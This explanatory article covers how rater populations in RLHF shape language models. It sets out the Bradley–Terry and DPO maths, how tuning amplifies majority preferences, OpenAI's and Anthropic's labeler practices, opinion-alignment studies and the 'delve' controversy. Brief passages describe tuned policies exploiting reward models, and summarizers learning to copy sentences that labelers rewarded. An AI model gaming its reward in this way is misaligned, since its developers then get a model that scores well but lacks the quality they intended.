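# Local expert raters and outsourced labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

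## How raters' choices become model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The method grew out of work on control problems and text summarization and became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use it mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, length, tact, or how much to hedge.

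The people who compare or score a model's answers are called raters, labelers or annotators. Many are outsourced labelers, hired through an outside firm or platform and often living in a lower-wage country. In-house raters work directly for the model's developer, under its supervision. Expert raters have professional training in the subject of the answers, unlike lay raters, who usually come from crowdsourcing platforms. Local raters belong to the community that will use the model. Critics sometimes propose replacing outsourced labelers with "local experts". Whether that is a good idea depends partly on how much the raters' identity affects the model's behaviour. A rater-population effect is a difference in behaviour that comes from drawing raters from one group rather than another.

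### From a comparison to a tuned model

The procedure starts with a language model that has been trained on a very large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For any prompt, this model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call such an assignment a policy.

The starting model produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the longer answer. The rater may have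 known it was correct, or may have liked the caution or the full sentences. The dataset entry is the same in each case, and a model trained on many such pairs may learn to hedge as well as to answer accurately.

Some interfaces let raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-step scale. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that the winning answer may be wrong, because the rater may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

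The next step turns the pairs into a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The modelled probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring of two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 90% when they differ by 2.2. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model then replaces the raters and scores answers that no human has seen. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this step, so a fairly small number of people making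 a limited number of choices shaped the answers to everything users later asked.

Finally the developer tunes the policy. Simply maximizing the reward would be risky, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find answers that score well and are bad. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

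tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is its probability before training, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The larger β is, the less the reward matters and the closer the model stays to its starting point. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for a long time mostly proximal policy optimization, gets the model approximately to this result.

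Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can also read this relation backwards. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its tuned and its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When a rater compares two answers to one prompt, that extra term cancels. One can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Writing π for the policy in training, π₀ for the starting policy and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the quantity to minimize for each pair is

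−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher.

DPO is much simpler to run, but the choice of raters still matters. Both methods fit a single scale of rewards to all the pairs, and neither formula has a term for the person who made the choice. Liu and colleagues write that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. When they do not, the estimated reward can be biased, and the tuned model may suit the intended users badly.

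### Two groups of raters, one model

Suppose group 1 prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. The groups could be people from two countries, or doctors and laypeople. If 60% of the raters come from group 1, raters choose A 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the time. If only 30% come from group 1, raters choose A 41% of the time.

If p is the share of raters who prefer A to B, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the data exactly has r(A) − r(B) equal to the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). Tuning divides this difference by β and exponentiates it, which raises the odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result and notes that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives a power between 10 and 100.

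If β = 0.1 and the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the tuned model's odds of giving A are the rater mix's odds for A raised to the tenth power. For the 60/40 mix, the odds are 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, and the tenth power is about 134, so the tuned model gives A about 99% of the time. For the 30/70 mix, the odds are 0.69 and the tenth power is 0.026, so it gives A about 3% of the time.

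| Raters from group 1 | Choices for A | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | practically always |
| 60% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 46% | 52.2% | 71% |
| 40% | 48% | 31% |
| 30% | 41% | 2.6% |
| 0% | 20% | practically never |

The model's answers change most when the pool's preferences are close to evenly split. Raising group 1's share of raters from 40% to 46%, a change that a recruiter might not notice between one batch of data and the next, takes A from under a third of the answers to over two thirds. Raising it from 60% to 100% changes almost nothing, because at 60% the model already answers A 99 times out of 100, even though the other 40% of raters, group 2, prefer B four times out of five. The mix of raters should therefore have a large effect on questions where the pool is nearly split, and almost none where both groups lean the same way, even if one leans much more strongly.

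*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. With β set to 0.1, the formula turns that split into a model that answers directly 98% of the time. A user who is in the minority on formality, detail and style gets the majority's preference on all three.

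Only the penalty term limits the problem it appears to cause. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without a penalty, a 51% majority would be enough to remove the minority's answer entirely. If β = 1 and the model initially gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model would reproduce the raters' 62% to 38% split exactly.

The result in the example depends heavily on the even start. If the starting model gives A only once in a hundred times, the 62% majority lifts it to 57%. If it gives A once in ten thousand times, the same majority lifts it to a little over 1%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that the shift depends on how undecided the starting model was and nearly vanishes when that model was already confident. Raters therefore have the most influence where earlier training has left the model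 undecided. The formula describes an ideal optimum for a single prompt. Actual training only approximates it, and a reward model carries over what it has learned from other prompts, so the direction and steepness of the shift matter more than the exact percentages.

This exaggeration of majorities is often not a defect on matters of fact. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers. Majorities also help to cancel careless clicks. Slocum and colleagues trained on Anthropic's early preference data, where raters disagreed on 37% of pairs, and report that much of the variation is thought to be random noise. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two, so that a developer can set the variety of answers separately from their closeness to the starting model. At one setting,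 the tuned policy represents raters in proportion to their numbers. A setting between that and the standard method worked best in their experiments, because quality fell at the proportional setting. On questions of taste or value, there is no error for the majority to cancel, so the exaggeration only disadvantages the smaller group.

### What "local expert" bundles together

The two groups in the example differ only in their preferences. In practice, replacing an outsourced labeler with a local expert also changes where the rater comes from, what the rater knows, and who employs and instructs the rater. These changes plausibly affect different parts of the pipeline.

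Where raters come from affects what they like. A joke, a form of address or advice about a family quarrel may please raters in one country and offend those in another, and both groups are then reporting their preferences accurately. In terms of the model, the two groups have different rewards.

When an answer can be right or wrong, a rater's knowledge affects how reliably they choose the better one. Liu and colleagues describe a simple statistical way to represent this, which is to multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with a reliability of zero chooses at random, while one with a high value almost always picks the better answer. Using one number per person is crude, as they note, because the same person may be reliable on some topics and hopeless on others. It also leaves out the possibility that a rater's professional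 training changes their standards as well as their accuracy. A lawyer may dislike a confident answer that a layperson finds helpful, even if the lawyer has found no mistake in it.

Employment affects whether raters choose the answer they prefer or the one their employer wants. Whoever hires raters also writes their instructions, answers their questions about hard cases, and decides whose contract to renew. A rater who prefers short answers, but whose guidelines favour thorough ones, will mark the thorough answer as better. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

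Raters can be local, expert or outsourced in any combination. A Filipino nurse who rates medical answers through an outsourcing firm, for a chatbot that will serve patients in Manila, is all three. A software engineer employed by a San Francisco company who rates the same answers is in-house, and is neither local to those patients nor an expert in their care. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers would give raters in two countries the same instructions, pay and employer, and choose people with similar training. A company that replaces its vendor with specialists hired near its headquarters may well get a better model, but it can't tell which change improved the model because it changed the raters' location, expertise and employer at the same time.

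Raters can be local to the users or to the developer. Those local to the users share a language, customs and institutions with the people who will read the answers. Those local to the developer work close enough to its researchers to ask questions and be corrected. For an American company with mostly American users, the same raters can be both, which is probably why the two meanings are easy to confuse. For the same company's users in Jakarta, raters who are close to the users are usually far from the developer. Closeness to users is a reason to expect ratings that reflect the users' norms, while closeness to the developer is only a reason to expect ratings that reflect the developer's intentions.

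### What a rating is for

The attributes a developer should pay for depend on what it wants the ratings to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for ratings that the technical literature tends to conflate.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a rating they disagree with. The developer therefore needs raters it can select, train and correct, so in-house or closely supervised raters are the natural choice. Where raters come from matters only to the extent that it affects how well they can guess what the designers want.

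When raters serve as evidence, they provide information that the designers lack. For factual questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, the designers need expert raters. If the question is about a community's beliefs and preferences, such as whether its members find a word offensive, they need either a representative sample of that community or people who are unusually good at judging what its members think. Local raters are the obvious candidates for these questions, and a professional qualification adds little.

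When raters act as an authority, their decisions count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater lacks this standing, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their choices. Coyne's example from the technical literature is jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which a practitioner specifies which groups determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. Local experts do not fit this role very well, because experts are selected in a way that makes them unrepresentative, and a handful of local people recruited by a vendor is not a random sample of any population.

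Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a developer even though it hires, pays and instructs them, because the developer could keep at arm's length from them, as governments do with the independent agencies they set up. This seems right, but it makes the role demanding. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with its researchers, or trains them on worked examples until they conform, takes away the independence their authority depends on. For this reason, Coyne regards a mixture of authority and extension as plainly inconsistent. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are drawn at random.

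The wording of a task pushes raters toward one role. Asking which answer best fits company policy treats them as an extension of the company. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive treats them as a source of evidence about other people's views, and asking whether the system should be able to produce such an answer invites them to use their own authority. Many instructions name only a quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and leave raters to work out whose standard to apply. Coyne suspects that this explains part of the disagreement in preference data.

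Since no single role for raters suits every task, Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities. Style can follow the designers' preferences, because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. Raters should provide evidence for factual accuracy, where they need to know the subject, and for offensiveness, where the evidence concerns community standards. Political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer, call for raters with the authority to decide. Separate pipelines cost more than a single one, and they leave open how to weigh the qualities against each other when they conflict. That problem also exists in a single pipeline, where the qualities are weighed without anyone deciding how.

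### Agreement between raters

Developers and researchers commonly check ratings by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters' judgments of the same item match. Three measures are common.

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two people who each mark 95% of answers as safe at random, without reading them, will agree on about 90%.

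Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, corrected for chance. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters systematically disagree.

The intraclass correlation applies to numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 5. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value near 1 means that it hardly matters which rater scored an answer, while a value near 0 means that the scores carry almost no information about which answers are better.

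High agreement is a sensible goal when there is one right verdict, as there is for extension and for evidence about facts. Coyne argues that it is the wrong test where raters represent a population or exercise authority, because disagreement may be what they are there to report. An overall agreement figure can also hide a split between groups. In the earlier example, two members of group 1, choosing independently, both pick A or both pick B 82% of the time, and two members of group 2 agree 68% of the time. A member of group 1 and a member of group 2 agree only 26% of the time. In a pool mixed 60/40, overall agreement is 53%, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the raters were careless and drop the ones who differed most from the majority. Most of those would come from group 2, so the next model would suit group 2 even less.

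### Where human ratings enter in 2026

Human comparisons were once the only practical way to steer a chat model, but by 2026 they are one of several methods. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward correct ones without human raters. For much of the rest, another language model compares the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the early large-scale example, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. A newer approach uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert shows one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. It combines hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures, with looser principles about clarity and engaging language. A model scores each answer against the rubric. Models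 often write the rubrics too, although hiring professionals to write them has become a business of its own.

Cost explains a good part of the shift to AI feedback, since a preference from a human costs a dollar or more and one from a model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting enough ratings averages out the noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that an AI judge applies every time.

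People still do part of this work, and Lambert writes in the version of the textbook dated 29 November 2026 that their share varies by stage. Models now write most of the example answers for fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference data, academic studies find that AI feedback does about as well as human feedback, yet leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still create the tests and establish the correct answers. Some pipelines send the difficult comparisons to humans and the rest to a model. For several of its Nemotron models, NVIDIA has combined human preferences collected through the vendor Scale AI with feedback from language models. The balance between human and AI feedback at the leading laboratories is not publicly known.

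Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published terms and policies. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) states that the later training stages aim to make the model's behaviour match the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should act, and that the training data may include feedback from users. AI models now do some of the judging. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposite political sides, another Claude model graded the answers. In a test of how Claude Haiku 5.5 handles conversations about elections, an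 AI model played the user, following instructions written by policy experts, so the experts contributed their knowledge before the conversation started instead of rating it at the end.

The choice of raters probably matters most for style, contested values and specialist questions that no program can check. It may also matter indirectly, because the models now used as judges have generally been through preference training themselves and could pass on the tastes of the people who rated them. Outsiders can seldom trace these effects because, according to Lambert, no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Anyone who wants to measure how the choice of raters affects a model will therefore usually have to recruit their own raters.

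## OpenAI's change from outsourced labelers to closely supervised contractors

Leading AI laboratories publish little about the people who rate their models' answers. OpenAI was more open between 2019 and 2022, when overlapping teams there wrote three papers describing how they hired and managed their raters. In the first project, the raters rewarded the wrong thing. In the second, the researchers changed how they supervised the raters, and in the third, they asked whose preferences their model reflected.

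### Summarizers that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comparisons bought from Scale AI, a company that sells data labeling done by freelancers. The researchers' software sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale returned the number of the one a labeler had picked. The researchers explained the task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

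This was enough for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue passages from books in a cheerful style, and labelers preferred its versions to the untuned model's 88% of the time. Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, and they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, to the model's summaries.

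Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for the labelers' preference for copied sentences. The first was that the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so a conscientious labeler could have favoured them. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each of two models and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why labelers so often rejected summaries written by people. The researchers also suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether the sentences appeared in the source, which is quick and easy. They concluded that the labelers had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn.

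To check quality, Scale had a few trusted labelers agree on answers to a set of benchmark items, mixed these items in with the real work, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This could not catch a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted if the trusted labelers shared it. Training also used new labels as they came in, so the model might already have learned from a poor worker's choices by the time Scale spotted that worker.

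One accident shows how little contact the researchers had with the labelers. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, which trained the model to produce whatever labelers rated lowest. The instructions had told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced only that. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

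### Supervision by the researchers themselves

To fix the mismatch, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches instead of feeding them into training continuously. This gave them time to check the labels. They also began to deal with the labelers directly.

The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New recruits did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

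In the main task, labelers read each summary before seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the post would miss, and presumably made it harder to rely on a quick check for copied sentences. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each person's items came from a common pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. Labelers had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and were paid by the hour. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

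OpenAI supervised these labelers more closely but still hired them through outside companies, namely the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling services Scale and Lionbridge. It did not require them to have professional knowledge of any subject. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. It is unclear whether the 2019 labelers lived in the same places, so location could have changed too.

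Labelers agreed with the researchers a good deal more in 2020 than in 2019. The raw figures are hard to compare because labelers chose among four options in 2019, when random picking would produce 25% agreement, and between two in 2020, when it would produce 50%. The last column below is adjusted so that random picking scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Summaries of Reddit posts | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
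|---|---|---|
| 2019, researcher and labeler | 38% or 46% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| 2019, two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020, researcher and labeler | 77% | 0.54 |
| 2020, two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |

The first row has two values because Ziegler and colleagues give 46% in their main text and 38% in an appendix. By either figure, labelers agreed with researchers much more often after the change, while researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, which suggests that the task had not simply become easier. The 77% applies to summaries from one small model, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate about 73% for the training data as a whole.

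Labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance, but we might also expect it if labelers learn the team's usual view. Suppose each researcher independently departs from that view on 16% of pairs. Two researchers will then agree on 73% of pairs, and a labeler who has learned the usual view perfectly will agree with any one researcher on 84%.

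It is harder to say how much the supervision improved the summaries, because the 2020 models were also larger and their training began from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that starting point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. Better evidence comes from summaries that simply copy the first three sentences of the text, because they involve no trained model. The 2019 labelers preferred these to the Reddit posters' own summaries 97% of the time, whereas in 2020 simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. However, Stiennon and colleagues had first removed many of the worst human summaries from the dataset, which may explain part of the difference. On news articles, the 2020 labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers checked these cases and mostly agreed with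 the labelers, so the 2019 labelers' preference for copying may have been reasonable for news.

Selecting labelers for agreement seems to have mattered less than teaching them. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers with poor agreement, the reward model did not improve. They had already dismissed the weakest performers, so this result doesn't show that anyone could do the job.

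Stiennon and colleagues considered researchers' judgments a reasonable standard for summaries, where people mostly agree about what is good. But they wrote that when people disagree about what behaviour is good, members of the affected groups should help define it and should be among the labelers.

### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, including requests on controversial subjects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, keeping the group small so that the researchers could stay in close contact with it.

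In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on each of the first two tasks and an average score of 6 on the third. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this for many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic category, so it relied on these self-assessments.

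A test like this weakens the link between where raters come from and what they reward. In the two-group example, members of different groups agree only 26% of the time. If the researchers belonged to group 1 and every test item were like those in the example, a candidate from group 2 who answered honestly would fail. A candidate who had worked out what the researchers wanted could pass, and would presumably keep answering that way afterward. Coyne regards testing raters against designers' labels as a clear sign that the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment.

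The labelers who passed agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had produced no training data, to test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of a few dozen people. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

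The held-out labelers had not taken the screening test, so the check shows that the preference for InstructGPT was not limited to people selected for agreeing with OpenAI. But they came from the same vendors, so it reveals little about how people from other places, or with other training, would have judged the answers. The comparison with GPT-3 is also an easy test, because two groups with quite different values could both prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often ignores them.

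Information about the labelers' origins comes from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had 5% each. Nearly 90% had a university degree, and about three quarters were under 35. The sample is so small that 22% is only four people. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) states that half of OpenAI's crowd workers are Filipino or Bangladeshi, a figure that probably comes from the eight Filipino and Bangladeshi respondents to this survey.

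Besides rating outputs, the contractors wrote the example answers on which InstructGPT trained before any comparisons took place, and most of the prompts for those examples. InstructGPT therefore learned directly from their prose, so any trace of the labelers in such a model could come from what they wrote or from what they preferred.

### A lighter touch at Anthropic

Anthropic took a different approach at about the same time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited US-based workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, along with some from Upwork. The researchers assessed workers by samples of their writing, not by whether they agreed with the researchers, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers.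 About 20 prolific workers supplied some 80% of the early data, and the researchers kept the best of them on. The workers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

On about 320 comparisons, the researchers and the crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, this is 0.26, close to the 2019 figure for Scale's labelers. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard. Open-ended conversation is also probably harder to agree about than summaries. Still, the result suggests that raters don't necessarily share a developer's judgments just because they live in its country. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited mainly in the United States. Yet its crowdworkers appear to have agreed with its researchers less than OpenAI's more international but closely supervised labelers agreed with theirs.

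Under this lighter supervision, workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although the researchers had asked them to reward honesty. Despite the low agreement, the reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%. The largest version also matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One possible explanation is that much of the disagreement was noise, which a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can average out.

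Bai and colleagues also tried Mechanical Turk workers from outside the United States and thought their data was considerably worse. They based this on spot checks, not a systematic study, so it is weak evidence about the effect of location. In *Constitutional AI*, published in late 2022, Anthropic used human comparisons only for helpfulness and had an AI model judge harmlessness.

### Whose opinions the tuned models matched

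If raters' values pass into a model, they should show in its answers to opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or Mormons.

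For a question with N ordered answers, the match between a model and a group is

1 − (distance between their answers) / (N − 1)

The distance is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". With only two answers, the distance is the difference in percentages. If 60% of a group approve of a president, a model that splits evenly between the two answers scores 0.90, while one that gives approval a probability of 99% scores 0.61. A group's score is the average over all questions.

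Santurkar and colleagues found that the models tuned on human feedback had shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. In the scores by political ideology, davinci is an untuned OpenAI model, and text-davinci-003 is one that OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
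| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched every group worse than the untuned one did, including liberals. It moved toward liberals only in the sense that their score fell least. The general fall is probably related to how concentrated the tuned model's answers were. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, and a model that certain cannot resemble a group whose members disagree. Tuning exaggerates majorities in this way, so the raters need not have held extreme or even strongly liberal views. The two models may also differ in more than their tuning, so feedback may not account for all of the change.

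The InstructGPT survey is consistent with these results on education, since nearly all the respondents had degrees, but the shift toward wealthy Americans is harder to connect with freelancers from the Philippines and Bangladesh. Santurkar and colleagues also found that the otherwise liberal text-davinci models gave conservative answers on religion, which labelers from more religious countries could explain. But all 60 comparison groups are American, so the scores do not measure whether the models resembled Filipinos or Bangladeshis. The survey also covered InstructGPT's labelers, who may not be the people who rated answers for the later models.

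### Why origin and opinion come apart

One reason to expect only a loose connection between raters' nationality and a model's opinions is that raters follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so labelers with the same backgrounds applied different standards. For the evaluation, they also told labelers to consider an international audience and not to assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" is the president of the United States. An American rater who follows this advice will reward answers that are less American than the rater's own habits.

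Instructions to labelers can also shape a model's style. InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one does not know. Someone who knew only the labelers' nationalities might have attributed the hedging to their culture.

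Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had tuned the model partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, whom the company admitted from a waiting list for most of the project. The first people on the list were OpenAI employees, which biased the eventual group of customers toward the company's own networks. Only 7.7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. The model's answers to a poll on gun control must therefore have depended heavily on how it generalized from what labelers taught it about other subjects.

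That generalization starts from what the model learned in its earlier training on text, much of it from the internet. Feedback has the most influence where that training did not already strongly favor one kind of answer. A mild preference among raters for polite, educated-sounding answers might therefore also make the model more likely to express the opinions that usually accompany such language online, even if the raters don't share them. This is speculation, but it would explain how a model could come to sound like an American graduate even if no American graduates rated its answers.

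Later work gives some support to the view that raters only partly explain a model's opinions. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared open models before and after each stage of tuning, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Tuning moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, while the balance between the United States and Brazil, Germany or Australia stayed about the same. The study covered four chat models, and for three of them the preference data came from GPT-4 rather than from people. A shift toward American opinion evidently doesn't require human raters at that stage, though the preferences of OpenAI's raters could still have affected these models indirectly through GPT-4.

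A bias in a reward model does not always carry over to the language model tuned with it. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 opinionated questions about countries from Reddit and used them to test Starling, a system trained on GPT-4's judgments. Starling's reward model scored the United States above 99.4% of other countries on average, but the tuned language model did not seem to pick up this bias.

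Their results on English dialects suggest that the gap in accuracy between dialects came mostly from an earlier stage of training. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Before tuning, they did about equally badly on all three. Training one model, Mistral, on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. The preference stage that followed had much less effect. A developer who replaced only the people comparing answers would have left most of that gap in place.

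## The word "delve" and raters in Africa and Asia

The best-known claim that outsourced raters changed a chatbot's style concerns the verb "delve". By early 2024, many people had noticed that ChatGPT used it unusually often. On 7 April the American investor Paul Graham posted that the word in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and the post drew over 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them long before chatbots existed. On 16 April, Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He explained that African workers had supplied training examples in their own English, and that the resulting system "writes slightly like an African". Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes and disputes this explanation in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard)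 language ideologies in World Englishes*.

Raters could be the source of ChatGPT's "delve" only if the word is more common in their English, they write or reward it, and training passes the habit on to the model. This is plausible, since OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT as well as rating its outputs. But little is publicly known about where ChatGPT's raters lived, and none of the three largest nationalities in a small survey of InstructGPT's labelers was African.

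### How common "delve" is in Nigerian English

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for "delve" and other words that ChatGPT overuses in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties. They found no evidence that the words were especially common in any one variety. Ugwuanyi searched a large collection of online news and found "delve into" most often in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. The phrase was less common in Nigerian and Ghanaian English.

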